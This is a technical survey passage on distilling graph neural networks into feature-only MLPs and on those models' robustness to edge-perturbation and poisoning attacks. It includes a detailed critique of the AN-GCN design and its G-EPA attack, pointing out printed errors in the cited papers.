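The first sum covers the labelled nodes $V^L$ and uses the cross-entropy between the prediction and the true label $y_v$. The second covers all the nodes $V$ available in training and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two sums. Zhang and colleagues found that a nonzero $\lambda$ helped little and set $\lambda = 0$ for all their reported results, so their students learned only from the teacher.

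The teacher term gives the student more to learn from, with up to 2,485 soft labels instead of 140 true ones on the version of Cora used here. Soft labels also show how the teacher divides its confidence between classes. As a result, the student's predictions follow the graph much more closely than a plain MLP's. On a measure of how well predictions agree across edges, where 1 is perfect agreement, the average over five graphs was 0.92 for the teacher, 0.90 for GLNN and 0.76 for the MLP.

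To test the method on new nodes, Zhang and colleagues removed 20% of the test nodes and all their edges before training. The table shows accuracy on these new nodes, then how far the student is ahead of or behind the teacher on them and on the test nodes left in the training graph. Amazon Photo and ogbn-products are graphs of products, and ogbn-products has 2.4 million nodes. The teacher is a version of GraphSAGE that averages a node with its neighbours, much as a GCN does.

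| Graph | Teacher, new nodes | MLP, new nodes | GLNN, new nodes | GLNN minus teacher, new nodes | GLNN minus teacher, training-graph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.3 | 59.1 | 73.8 | −7.5 | +0.6 |
| Citeseer | 69.8 | 60.1 | 69.3 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| PubMed | 75.3 | 66.9 | 74.3 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Computers | 82.1 | 67.8 | 80.9 | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| Amazon Photo | 91.5 | 79.4 | 91.2 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
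| ogbn-arxiv | 70.6 | 55.4 | 59.7 | −10.9 | −4.3 |
| ogbn-products | 76.9 | 63.7 | 75.2 | −1.7 | −0.6 |

The GLNN figure for new nodes on ogbn-arxiv is calculated from the differences and combined score stated in the paper. The paper's table lists 60.5, which is inconsistent with those numbers.

On five of the seven graphs, the student's accuracy on new nodes comes within two points of the teacher's, a small loss for dropping the edges. The exceptions are Cora and ogbn-arxiv. The official split of ogbn-arxiv separates papers by date, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this makes the test papers too different from the training papers for a student without neighbour information to classify well.

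The results in the last column overstate how well the student can classify nodes without edges. For nodes in the training graph, the student trains on soft labels that the teacher computed using those nodes' edges. A large enough student could memorise these labels, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the transductive test can then amount to a sanity check. Results on new nodes better show how far features can replace edges.

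The student's accuracy depends on its size and the quality of its teacher. The MLPs in the table have hidden layers four times as wide as the teacher's on ogbn-arxiv and eight times as wide on ogbn-products. With equal widths, the student trailed the teacher by 9.8 points on ogbn-products in the transductive test. A wide student trained on a stronger teacher with 84.2% accuracy reached 82.9%. The wide student still took only 7.6 milliseconds to classify ten new nodes, compared with 2,071 for GraphSAGE.

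### What a student can learn from soft labels

*Heuristic Methods are Good Teachers to Distill MLPs for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) studies distillation for a related task, predicting which edges exist. It shows that a student that receives only features can learn only the average of the teacher's output over all cases with those features. The same reasoning applies to node classification. Suppose two papers use the same words, but the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for the same class because they cite different papers. The student must give both the same output, and 0.6 minimises the total KL divergence. No change to the student's training can recover the difference between 0.9 and 0.3, because it came from the edges.

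Later methods mostly try to choose or weight the soft labels better. *Quantifying the Knowledge in GNNs for Reliable Distillation into MLPs* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced KRD, which treats a soft label as more reliable if the teacher's uncertainty about the node changes little when noise is added. The student outperformed its teachers by 2.16% on average across seven datasets and three GNN architectures. *Heterophily-Aware Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) works on hypergraphs, where one edge can join many nodes, and gives less weight to soft labels of nodes whose neighbours tend to belong to other classes.

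Recent gains over GLNN are small. *Distilling Graph Geometry* (2026) adjusts the distillation loss using the graph's curvature, a measure of its local shape. With a GCN teacher, its student reached 82.1% on Cora against GLNN's 81.4%, and 72.4% on Citeseer against 72.1%. The differences on PubMed and two product graphs were within the noise. The tests were transductive, so they do not show whether the method helps with new nodes, where GLNN loses the most accuracy on Cora.

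### NOSMOG: position features bring the edges back

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *NOSMOG*, close more of the gap by giving the student extra input. They run DeepWalk, which like Node2Vec learns a vector $P_v$ for each node from random walks, and join that vector to the node's own features $C_v$:

$$\hat y_v = \mathrm{MLP}\big([C_v, P_v]\big).$$

The training loss has four terms, with weights $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\eta$:

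$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \mu \left\lVert S_{\text{GNN}} - S_{\text{MLP}} \right\rVert_F^2 + \eta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The matrices $S_{\text{GNN}}$ and $S_{\text{MLP}}$ contain the similarity between every pair of nodes, computed from each model's internal representations, so the third term makes the student group nodes as the teacher does. The last term trains the student on features altered to maximize the loss.

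The position features account for most of the gain on the two large graphs. Without them, transductive accuracy falls from 71.7% to 62.7% on ogbn-arxiv and from 78.5% to 63.8% on ogbn-products. On the five smaller graphs, it falls by 0.5 to 2.6 points. The features also help with new nodes. NOSMOG reaches 81.4% on new Cora nodes, compared with 81.0% for its teacher and 73.2% for GLNN in the same experiments.

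Achieving this accuracy requires edges at prediction time. A new node has no DeepWalk vector, so Tian and colleagues use its links to the training graph and average its neighbours' vectors. An attacker who adds links to the new node changes that average. If two genuine neighbours have values of +1.0 and +0.6 in one coordinate, the new node gets +0.8. One false link to a node at −2.0 lowers this to −0.13. The prediction may not change, because it also depends on the node's own features, but the attacker can once again influence it by changing only edges.

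NOSMOG is "noise-robust" with respect to the node features $C_v$, the only input its adversarial training alters. When Tian and colleagues replaced $C_v$ with pure noise in another test, NOSMOG still did about as well as a GNN. The position vectors therefore carry enough information to classify many nodes by themselves, which makes them a valuable target for attackers.

The benefit of position features also depends on the baseline. On new ogbn-products nodes, NOSMOG reached 77.0%, compared with 63.4% for the GLNN in its tables, which had not been widened. The wider student of Zhang and colleagues reached 75.2%, so position features may add about two points there instead of fourteen. On ogbn-arxiv, NOSMOG still beats the wider student by about ten points.

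Several other students take structural input, though their names do not always make this clear. The main version of *SA-MLP* (2022), short for "structure-aware MLP", takes the graph structure as input, while a variant approximates it. *Teaching MLP More Graph Information* (2024) adds positional encodings to the initial features. By contrast, *Edge-free but Structure-aware* (2023) keeps edges out of the input and tries to transfer structure through distillation alone. *TINED* (2024) offers both options. On Citeseer, its feature-only student reaches 74.4% accuracy, one point below the 75.4% of the student that depends on the graph.

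### Why edges changed after training have no effect

No experiment is needed to show that a student with feature-only input is immune to evasion through edges. Once training ends, $\theta$ is fixed and the prediction for node $v$ is $f_\theta(x_v)$, which does not depend on the adjacency matrix $A$. Replacing $A$ with any $A'$ therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, so accuracy under such an attack equals clean accuracy for every budget $\Delta$, even if the attacker knows all the weights.

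| Classifier | Use of edges in training | Use of edges at prediction | Can edges changed after training alter a prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | None | None | No |
| Graph-MLP | In the loss | None | No |
| GLNN | Through the teacher | None | No |
| NOSMOG, node in the training graph | Through the teacher and position vectors | None if it reuses stored vectors | Only if the vectors are recomputed |
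| NOSMOG, new node | Through the teacher and position vectors | Links to the training graph | Yes |

The argument fails if the features depend on edges, as a follower count does, or if a later step uses the graph. *Graph Knowledge Distillation to Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an early student that still needed the graph at prediction time because it combined an MLP with label propagation, which spreads labels along edges.

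Retraining also ends the student's immunity to false links. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company might retrain its model every week on a graph that includes the nodes added since the last run. False links created during the week cannot affect the current student, but they enter the training graph for the next one and become a poisoning attack.

Immunity to an attack also doesn't guarantee the best accuracy under it, because an immune model can start out much less accurate. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) computes the accuracy that models are guaranteed to keep when an attacker tampers with training data. Most of its GNNs had a higher guaranteed accuracy than an MLP, even when the attacker could alter only unlabelled nodes, which the MLP does not train on.

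### Poisoning through the teacher

An attacker who changes edges before training can affect GLNN through the soft labels. The false edges affect the teacher's weights, and then its outputs again when it computes the soft labels on the same graph. With $\lambda = 0$, the student trains on the soft labels alone, with no true labels to correct those errors. A larger $\lambda$ would help only a little on a graph like Cora, where 140 nodes have true labels.

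A student that faithfully copied the GCN that Zügner and Günnemann poisoned on Citeseer would be less accurate than a baseline that ignores the graph, and the defender would have done better to train an MLP on the labels. *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found that, even without an attacker, distillation lowered a student's accuracy when the teacher was the weaker model.

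A student might also correct some of the damage. If an attacker spoils the soft labels of a few nodes but many others with similar features keep good ones, the student tends to predict something close to the average. This should help most against an attack on a single node, and less against a global attack such as Metattack. A large student could also memorise the attacked node's bad soft label instead of averaging it with the others.

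A search of arXiv up to October 2026 found no paper that trains a GNN on a poisoned graph, distils it into an MLP and measures the student's accuracy, so the size of the risk is unknown. The experiment would be simple. Comparing the student with its poisoned teacher would show whether distillation undoes any of the damage, and comparing it with an MLP trained on labels alone would show whether distillation is still worth doing.

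Methods that discount unreliable soft labels might help. Most edges that Metattack adds join nodes of different classes, so a rule that gives less weight to nodes with many neighbours from other classes could reduce the influence of poisoned soft labels. But an attacker who knows the rule could look for edges that do damage without lowering a node's weight. KRD's student also learns from the soft labels of some neighbouring nodes, so a false edge could expose it to the soft label of an unrelated node.

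Experiments on images show that distillation sometimes blocks a backdoor and sometimes passes it from teacher to student. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *INK* (2023), four existing backdoors mostly failed to pass to the student, but a new one designed to survive distillation worked at least as well on the student as on the teacher. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the student even when the teacher is clean, by poisoning the images used for distillation. A shop that distils on all its accounts would likewise include any that an attacker had created, though Ma did not test whether the same attack works on graph data.

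### Altered features and links the student never receives

When Zhang and colleagues mixed random noise into the features, GLNN and the MLP lost accuracy faster than the teacher. When the features on Amazon Computers were pure noise, the MLP scored 6.5% on new nodes and GLNN scored 25.4%. GLNN had only learned from the soft labels which classes were common, so its higher score does not show resistance to noise.

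The closest test of a student under attack is in *Diffusion-Assisted Distillation for Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning with MLPs* (2025), which distils representations learned without labels. Its student, DAD-SGM, held up better than other distilled MLPs on Cora and PubMed under random noise and under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). As the random noise increased, it also overtook its teacher. FGSM changes every feature by the same small amount $\alpha$, in the direction that raises the loss:

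$$x_v^* = x_v + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(h_v^{\text{student}}, h_v^{\text{teacher}})\big).$$

This is a weak test of security. The attack takes a single step, and it aims to separate the student's representation from the teacher's rather than to cause a wrong label directly. It is also unrealistic for bags of words, since a paper can't be edited to contain 0.05 more of each vocabulary word. A better test would add or remove a few well-chosen words. *AdaGMLP* (Lu and Zhao, 2024) addresses missing features by combining several students and training them on incomplete inputs, but accidental gaps are easier to handle than changes chosen by an attacker.

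The student can misclassify a new node even without an attack, because the node's label may depend on links that the student never receives. Two new accounts with the same profile get the same prediction, even if one is linked only to known fraudsters. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme case of a graph where each node's label is its number of neighbours and the features are unrelated to that number, so an MLP cannot learn the labels. Pokec, a social network with 1.6 million users, comes close to that case. On Pokec, a simple model that uses only the edges beats most GNNs and also beats GLNN.

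## Generating node positions from noise: AN-GCN

The feature-only students of the previous section fail when a node's label depends on links that its features do not reveal. AN-GCN (anonymous graph convolutional network) is meant to keep a GCN's averaging over the graph without reading any edges at prediction time. A second neural network generates each node's position in the graph from random noise, and the classifier uses this position instead of computing one from the edges. Liu (2020) proposed the design in the preprint *Anonymized GCN*. The journal version, *AN-GCN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), first appeared online in 2022.

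Liu and colleagues trace the weakness of GCNs to what they call the "edge-reading permission". For example, a lender that predicts its customers' credit from the links between them has to give the model access to a database of those links, and anyone who can alter the database can alter the predictions. Once AN-GCN is trained, the database needs to hold only the customers' features.

### The spectral convolution

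AN-GCN uses a spectral convolution, an older and more expensive relative of the GCN layer. It starts from the graph Laplacian $L = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees. The Laplacian is symmetric, so it can be written as

$$L = U \Lambda U^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of $L$, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the matching eigenvalues. An eigenvector gives one number to each node. If its eigenvalue is small, linked nodes get similar numbers, and if it is large, the numbers differ sharply across edges. The layer computes

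$$X^E = \sigma\left(U\, g_\theta\, U^\top X\right), \qquad g_\theta = \mathrm{diag}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N).$$

Multiplying by $U^\top$ rewrites the features as a mixture of eigenvectors. The learned weights $\theta_l$ strengthen or weaken each part of the mixture, and multiplying by $U$ turns the result back into one representation per node. There is one weight per eigenvector, so Cora needs 2,708 weights.

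For example, a graph of three nodes in a line, 1–2–3, has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3 and eigenvectors $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-2,1)/\sqrt6$. Suppose each node has one feature, the weights are $\theta = (1, 0.5, 0)$, and there is no nonlinear step.

| Node | Row of $U$ | Feature | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.577, 0.707, 0.408) | +0.90 | +0.575 |
| 2 | (0.577, 0, −0.816) | +0.30 | +0.200 |
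| 3 | (0.577, −0.707, 0.408) | −0.60 | −0.175 |

In the eigenvector basis, the features are (0.346, 1.061, −0.122), and applying the weights gives (0.346, 0.530, 0). Each node's output is the dot product of this weighted vector and the node's row of $U$. The outputs are closer together than the original features, much as they would be after averaging over neighbours.

### Does a row of eigenvectors locate a node?

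Let $u(v)$ be row $v$ of $U$. The output for node $v$ is

$$x^E_v = \sigma\left(u(v)\, g_\theta\, U^\top X\right).$$

Everything to the right of $u(v)$ is the same for every node, so the row $u(v)$ alone determines which node's result we get. AN-GCN depends on this, which is why the row is called the node's position. If a generator can supply a suitable row, the classifier no longer has to compute it from the edges.

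Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim in their "node localization theorem", which holds that a GCN locates node $v$ during training according to $u(v)$. Their proof treats the node features as a signal that spreads over the graph like heat as training goes on:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -k L f, \qquad f_v(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, e^{-k\lambda_i t}\, u_i(v).$$

(The article prints $e^{\lambda_i t}$ in the solution, which would make the signal grow instead of fade.) Liu and colleagues then replace the nonlinear function $\sigma$ with a linear one and treat the learned weights and the mixed features as constants. In the resulting formula for node $v$, they find that only $u(v)$ relates to the graph, and they conclude that the GCN uses it to locate the node.

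The heat equation is a poor model of training because gradient descent changes the weights while the input features stay fixed. The formula also depends on more of the graph than the conclusion allows. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ come from the edges. The constants also depend on the edges, and on every other node's starting features, because fitting the solution to the starting features gives $c_i = \sum_j u_i(j) f_j(0)$.

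A row does not even identify a node without the rest of the matrix. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, and software may return either version. If the second eigenvector in the example changes sign, nodes 1 and 3 swap rows. The outputs stay the same because that eigenvector also changes sign in $U^\top$.

Two experiments on the theorem have similar limits. In one, Liu and colleagues took a node in Cora and its best-connected neighbours and multiplied their rows, one at a time, by factors between 0.99 and 0.50. The node's representation moved sharply only when they scaled its own row. This follows from the algebra, because a node's own row multiplies the entire result, while any other row affects only one term of a sum. In the three-node example, halving node 1's row changes its output from 0.575 to 0.156, while halving node 2's row changes node 1's output only to 0.525.

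In the other experiment, they deleted a node, joined its neighbours to one another, and recomputed the eigenvectors. They did this for the 500 nodes with the most neighbours. The rows of the deleted node's direct neighbours changed most, and those of nodes two or three steps away changed less. This is better evidence that rows reflect location, but it also shows that changing the edges around one node alters the rows of others.

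The theorem's weakness matters little for the design, because AN-GCN needs only the formula for $x^E_v$. It works if the generated rows lead to correct labels, even if they don't match the true rows.

### One noise interval per node

The generator is a fully connected neural network that takes a random number and outputs a row of $N$ numbers. It has to produce a different row for each node, so the random number for each node is drawn from that node's own normal distribution. Liu and colleagues call this arrangement the "staggered Gaussian distribution". The distributions all have the same standard deviation $s$ but different centres, spaced so that neighbouring curves meet where the density has fallen to a chosen level $e$.

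The distance from the centre $\mu$ to that meeting point follows from the normal density:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,s} \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2s^2}\right) = e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = |x-\mu| = s\sqrt{-2\log\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,s\,e\right)}.$$

For $s = 1$ and $e = 0.01$, this half-width is 2.72. Liu and colleagues print $2s\sqrt{\log(\sqrt{2\pi}\,s\,e)}$, which is imaginary because the level $e$ must lie below the density's peak of $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,s)$, making the logarithm negative. The formula needs a minus sign before the logarithm, and the factor of 2 belongs inside the root. With only the sign corrected, the half-width would be 3.84, where the density is about 0.00025 instead of 0.01.

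With the correct $r$, node $n$ has its centre at

$$\mu_n = (2n - N - 1)\,r.$$

Three nodes would have centres at −5.43, 0 and +5.43. On Cora, the centres would run from about −7,350 to +7,350. The intervals only touch, but the curves overlap slightly, so about 0.7% of the numbers drawn for a node fall in another node's interval. There, the generator was trained to produce a different row. Choosing $e = 0.001$ increases the half-width to 3.46 and reduces this share to about 0.05%.

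The generator therefore uses the noise to identify which node to produce. It works as an approximate lookup table from node numbers to rows, and the randomness within an interval contributes little to the task. A network that took the node number directly could do the same job. The printed error in the spacing does not affect this argument, since any spacing that keeps the intervals apart would work.

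### A discriminator that is also the classifier

AN-GCN trains the generator like that of a generative adversarial network (GAN). In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to produce artificial examples that pass for real, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In AN-GCN, the discriminator is itself a spectral GCN that assigns nodes to classes, which is why Liu and colleagues call it "self-contained". The discriminator consists of a diagonal weight matrix $D_{\text{enc}}$, which replaces $g_\theta$, and a matrix $D_{\text{dec}}$ that turns the result into class scores.

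For a node $v$, the discriminator computes scores from the true row and from the generated row $u^G(v)$:

$$y_v^{\text{real}} = \sigma\left(u(v)\, D_{\text{enc}}\, U^\top X\, D_{\text{dec}}\right), \qquad y_v^{\text{fake}} = \sigma\left(u^G(v)\, D_{\text{enc}}\, U^D X\, D_{\text{dec}}\right).$$

The matrix $U^D$ starts out holding the true eigenvectors and changes during training. (The journal article prints both formulas with node $v$'s features alone, but the dimensions of the matrices require the features of all nodes, as does its own formula for training the generator.)

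The discriminator's loss uses the cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ between the scores, after a sigmoid function $S$ has squeezed them into the range from 0 to 1, and a label:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathrm{CE}\left(S(y_v^{\text{real}}),\, \text{label}_v\right) + \mathrm{CE}\left(S(y_v^{\text{fake}}),\, \text{label}_w\right).$$

Here $w$ is a random node other than $v$. The discriminator thus learns to classify a node correctly when it has the true row, and to put it in a random class when it has the generated one. The random class is sometimes the right one, about one time in seven if there are seven equally common classes. The generator's loss pulls the other way:

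$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathrm{CE}\left(S(y_v^{\text{fake}}),\, \text{label}_v\right).$$

The discriminator's weights stay fixed while the generator trains, and the generator takes several steps for each discriminator step. This schedule matters because the finished system uses both networks together. The discriminator is trained to misclassify generated rows, so predictions are accurate only if the generator produces rows that the discriminator still classifies correctly.

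Neither loss compares the generated row with the true one. In the first version of the preprint, Liu explains that the generator should aim for accurate classification rather than just reproduce $U$. In the three-node example, suppose a positive output means the correct class for node 1. The row (0.1, 0.4, 5) gives an output of about +0.25, which is good enough, although the row is very different from the true one, (0.577, 0.707, 0.408). The last number doesn't affect the output because the weight for that eigenvector is zero.

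### How does the generator learn about unlabelled nodes?

Both losses require the label of node $v$, so the generator can learn a row that leads to the right class only if $v$ is labelled. An unlabelled node's noise interval encodes only its number, which usually contains no information about edges, and the generator's loss never uses the node's true row. The published formulas therefore do not explain how the generator finds useful positions for the nodes that need labels.

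Training on the labels of all nodes would fill this gap, and the first version of Liu's preprint can be read as doing so. Its training objective sums the losses over all $N$ nodes, and the preprint defines accuracy as the share of those nodes that the system classifies correctly. Neither the preprint nor Liu and colleagues' journal article specifies which nodes were used for training and which for testing.

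If the generator trained on the test nodes' labels, its accuracy would not measure how well it predicts unknown labels. The reported accuracy of about 82% is some evidence that it did not, because a network that can choose a separate row of 2,708 numbers for every node should come close to 100% on labels it has seen. Only the code or a full description of the split could settle this, and someone considering AN-GCN should check before relying on any of the accuracies below.

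### Replacing the true eigenvectors

Generating $u^G(v)$ takes the edges out of the left-hand matrix, but $U^D$ on the right begins as a copy of the true eigenvectors. Training replaces it gradually. Each time the discriminator's training reaches node $v$, column $v$ of $U^D$ moves a fraction $q$ of the way towards the generated row:

$$u^D_v \leftarrow u^D_v + q\left(u^G(v) - u^D_v\right).$$

After $k$ such updates, a fraction $(1-q)^k$ of the original column remains. With $q = 0.1$, 35% remains after 10 updates and about 1% after 44. The discriminator uses $U^D$ to mix the features of the whole graph, so replacing the matrix slowly gives the discriminator time to adapt.

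How much of the original eigenvectors survives depends on how often each node is drawn. The published algorithm draws one random node per discriminator epoch, and Liu and colleagues selected their Cora model at epoch 1,475. If that description is literal, about 58% of Cora's 2,708 nodes were never drawn, and their columns still hold the exact eigenvectors of the training graph. The code may well process many nodes per epoch, and then much less would remain.

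Liu acknowledged the problem in the first version of the preprint, which describes $U^D$ as prior information about the graph and gives no test for when that information has fallen to a safe level. The journal article instead states that the edge information has been eliminated, but it reports no measurement of how much remains in $U^D$. That amount affects whether the model's anonymity amounts to privacy.

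### Prediction from node numbers and features

Once $U^D$ has converged to the generated rows, the prediction for all nodes is

$$Y = \sigma\left(U^G\, D_{\text{enc}}\, (U^G)^\top X\, D_{\text{dec}}\right), \qquad U^G = \begin{bmatrix} G(Z_1) \\ \vdots \\ G(Z_N) \end{bmatrix},$$

where $Z_v$ is a number drawn from node $v$'s noise distribution and $G$ is the generator. The system needs only the node numbers and the features. The adjacency matrix appears nowhere, so AN-GCN is immune to edges changed after training for the same reason as an MLP. In the first version of the preprint, Liu ran no attacks on the model at all, on the grounds that there was nothing left to perturb.

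AN-GCN still lets other nodes influence a prediction. Apart from small variations in the noise, the product $M = U^G D_{\text{enc}} (U^G)^\top$ is a fixed matrix that sets how much each node's features count towards the prediction for every other node. An attacker who controls one node can therefore edit its features to change the prediction for another.

The three-node example makes this concrete if the generated rows happen to equal the true ones. The output for node 1 is then

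$$0.583 \times 0.9 + 0.333 \times 0.3 + 0.083 \times (-0.6) = 0.575.$$

If the attacker controls node 2 and changes its feature from +0.3 to −1.5, the output for node 1 falls to −0.025 and its predicted class flips, even though no edge has changed and neither have node 1's own features. The same attack has no effect on GLNN or an MLP, which would read only node 1's features. AN-GCN thus keeps some of the benefit of relational data but, like a GCN, remains vulnerable to influencer attacks through features.

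### Can an attacker who controls the edges force any prediction?

Liu and colleagues justify giving up the edges with a general claim about attacks. They argue that an attacker can control the output of any GCN precisely by choosing the right edges, so every defence that continues to read edges will fail in the end. They support this with an attack called the general edge-perturbing attack (G-EPA), which turns the search for harmful edges into something like ordinary training:

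1. Copy the target GCN into a surrogate and freeze its weights.
2. Let the surrogate run on a new adjacency matrix $\hat{A} = H + H^\top$, where $H$ is a matrix of adjustable numbers. The sum keeps the matrix symmetric, and a threshold turns each entry into 0 or 1.
3. Define the desired labels, with a wrong class for the target node and the original classes for all the others.
4. Adjust $H$ to bring the surrogate's predictions closer to the desired labels, with a penalty for changing the graph.

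To keep the attack hidden, the single-target version changes only edges that don't connect to the target. With many targets, the attack may change any edge, but changing a target's edges carries an extra penalty.

The penalty in the journal article is the sum of the entries of $A - \hat{A}$. Taken literally, this sum lets deletions and additions cancel and rewards the attacker for adding edges. Using absolute differences, as in the budget for structure attacks, would avoid both problems.

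Liu and colleagues argue that G-EPA can always succeed because GNNs with enough parameters can compute any function, a claim for which they cite Loukas (2019). They describe the attack as essentially the same as training another GCN. But the universality result assumes that the GNN's weights can change. The attack freezes the weights and changes only the edges, and nothing guarantees that changing the edges alone can produce every output.

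A GCN whose weights are all zero is a simple counterexample, because it gives the same output on every graph. A more useful one comes from the spectral convolution itself. If every $\theta_l$ equals 1, then

$$U g_\theta U^\top X = U U^\top X = X,$$

and the layer passes the features through unchanged whatever the edges are. Such a model reads the edges and ignores them. Even a model that does use its neighbours can limit the attacker. The classifier in the one-number example takes a plain mean over the neighbourhood, so if every node in the graph had a positive score, no choice of edges could make the mean negative.

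The claim that an attacker can force any output by changing edges therefore does not hold in general, so the argument that a robust classifier must stop using edges also fails. How much an attacker can change a particular model's output depends on the model's weights and on the features available in the graph.

G-EPA adds to the evidence that trained models are still vulnerable in practice. The latest version of the preprint reports the share of target nodes that each model misclassified because of the attack. The attack used a GCN to choose which edges to change, and the other models were then trained on the altered graph.

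| Number of targets | GCN | GCN with ChebNet layers | Graph attention network | GraphSAGE | DeepRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | 96% | 100% | 95% | 96% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 93.1% | 96.3% | 91.5% | 89.4% | 72.8% |

ChebNet is a spectral method that approximates the convolution with polynomials. The success rates are reported without an edge budget, so they cannot be compared with the results for Nettack.

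The last column is also hard to interpret because DeepRobust is a software library containing many attacks and defences, and the sources differ on which defence the figure refers to. The preprint cites a paper on learning a cleaner graph, and the journal article cites the library itself. *Graph Agent Network* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author, repeats the 72.8% but attributes it to a defence based on robust averaging. It also repeats the universality argument and, citing the AN-GCN article, describes the vulnerability of existing defences as "theoretically proven".

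### Accuracy on Cora and Citeseer

Liu and colleagues tested AN-GCN against poisoning by training it on graphs that Metattack had altered. The table gives the accuracies reported in the latest version of the preprint. GAT is the graph attention network, and RGCN is a defence that represents each node by a normal distribution to absorb the effects of malicious changes.

| Edges changed | Cora: GCN | GAT | RGCN | AN-GCN | Citeseer: GCN | GAT | RGCN | AN-GCN |
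|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.02 | 84.08 | 83.19 | 82.63 | 72.03 | 73.63 | 70.92 | 72.92 |
| 5% | 76.60 | 80.15 | 76.90 | 80.92 | 71.88 | 73.12 | 71.51 | 72.53 |
| 10% | 70.52 | 75.03 | 72.35 | 79.28 | 68.66 | 71.36 | 67.23 | 72.28 |
| 15% | 64.82 | 69.23 | 66.22 | 79.10 | 65.51 | 69.98 | 66.09 | 71.19 |
| 20% | 59.02 | 59.03 | 59.01 | 78.80 | 62.73 | 60.14 | 62.90 | 70.01 |
| 25% | 47.60 | 55.08 | 50.53 | 77.90 | 56.73 | 60.90 | 56.43 | 69.90 |

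On the clean graphs, AN-GCN beats the GCN but trails GAT by 1.5 points on Cora and 0.7 on Citeseer. It overtakes GAT as the attack grows. With a quarter of the edges changed, AN-GCN has lost 4.7 points on Cora, compared with 29.0 for GAT and 32.4 for the GCN. It then leads GAT, the next best model, by 22.8 points on Cora and 9.0 on Citeseer.

Edge-free prediction makes the model immune to edges changed after training, but here the attack came before training. The discriminator learned from the eigenvectors of the poisoned graph, and $U^D$ started as a copy of them. Something other than edge-free prediction must therefore explain these striking results.

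Part of the explanation may be that Metattack selects edges to harm a GCN, and the damage need not carry over fully to a spectral model with one free weight per eigenvector. The generator's dependence on labels may also contribute. If the generator trained on the test nodes' labels, it could produce rows that lead to the right answers even when the graph is badly damaged, and accuracy would barely change. Liu and colleagues did not remove or replace individual parts of the model to find out which is responsible.

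The AN-GCN paper also reports no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the design could choose which edges to change by calculating their effect on AN-GCN's own training, through the eigenvectors and the discriminator, rather than their effect on an ordinary GCN. AN-GCN's accuracy under Metattack is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the strongest attack with the same budget, and it is unclear how close the two are.

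An MLP would also have been a useful comparison. Its accuracy would be the same in every row, since it never uses the edges. On Cora, AN-GCN's advantage over an MLP trained on the same labels would be about three points under the strongest attack if the MLP reached 75%, but about twenty if it reached 58%. MLP accuracies from other papers cannot replace this comparison while the split is unknown.

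AN-GCN's reported accuracy varies slightly. The journal article's abstract gives 82.7% on the clean graph, the model selected at epoch 1,475 has 82.27%, and the preprint's table gives 82.63% with a spread of 0.59 points. Differences this small could come from repeated runs.

The claim that AN-GCN outperforms the state-of-the-art GCN is more of a concern because it is based on a comparison with a single-layer GCN, whose best accuracy over 1,500 epochs was 79.34%. AN-GCN's 82.27% is 2.93 percentage points higher, which the journal article misprints as "0.0293%".

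A one-layer GCN uses only a node's direct neighbours. The usual GCN has two layers, and Luo and colleagues showed that tuning it adds more than three points of accuracy on Cora. AN-GCN's three-point lead over a one-layer model is therefore weak evidence that generating positions improves accuracy on a clean graph. The preprint's table better supports the conclusion that AN-GCN loses little or no accuracy on clean data relative to ordinary GNNs, provided that its test labels were kept out of training.

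### When AN-GCN could be used

Liu and colleagues assume that the user can train AN-GCN on a clean graph, and treat poisoning as a secondary concern. A defender therefore needs a new snapshot of the graph that no attacker has touched for every retraining. An online shop that retrains each week on the latest purchases could not easily provide this.

The set of nodes must also stay the same, because the generator outputs exactly $N$ numbers, the discriminator has $N$ weights in $D_{\text{enc}}$, and each node has its own noise interval. A new account has no interval, and the generator has never learned a row for it, so AN-GCN cannot classify it without retraining. An MLP or GLNN could classify it from its features alone. Liu and colleagues leave graphs that change over time to future work.

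These conditions limit AN-GCN to a rather narrow use, which is protecting nodes in the training graph against edges that change after training. It cannot make a prediction for a fraudster who opens an account later, which is the typical case for evasion. Poisoning is the more natural threat to a fixed set of nodes, but AN-GCN has only experimental results against it and no guarantee.

The remaining case is a fixed group of nodes, such as the components of an established computer system, whose past edges can be trusted but whose later edges may be attacked. Even then, a GCN that kept a private copy of the trusted edges and ignored all later ones would be just as immune, so AN-GCN needs some advantage beyond memorising the clean graph.

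The model is also hard to scale to large graphs because it needs all the eigenvectors of the Laplacian. Computing them by standard methods takes time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes $N$. The eigenvector matrix $U$ has $N^2$ entries, nearly all nonzero even if the graph has few edges.

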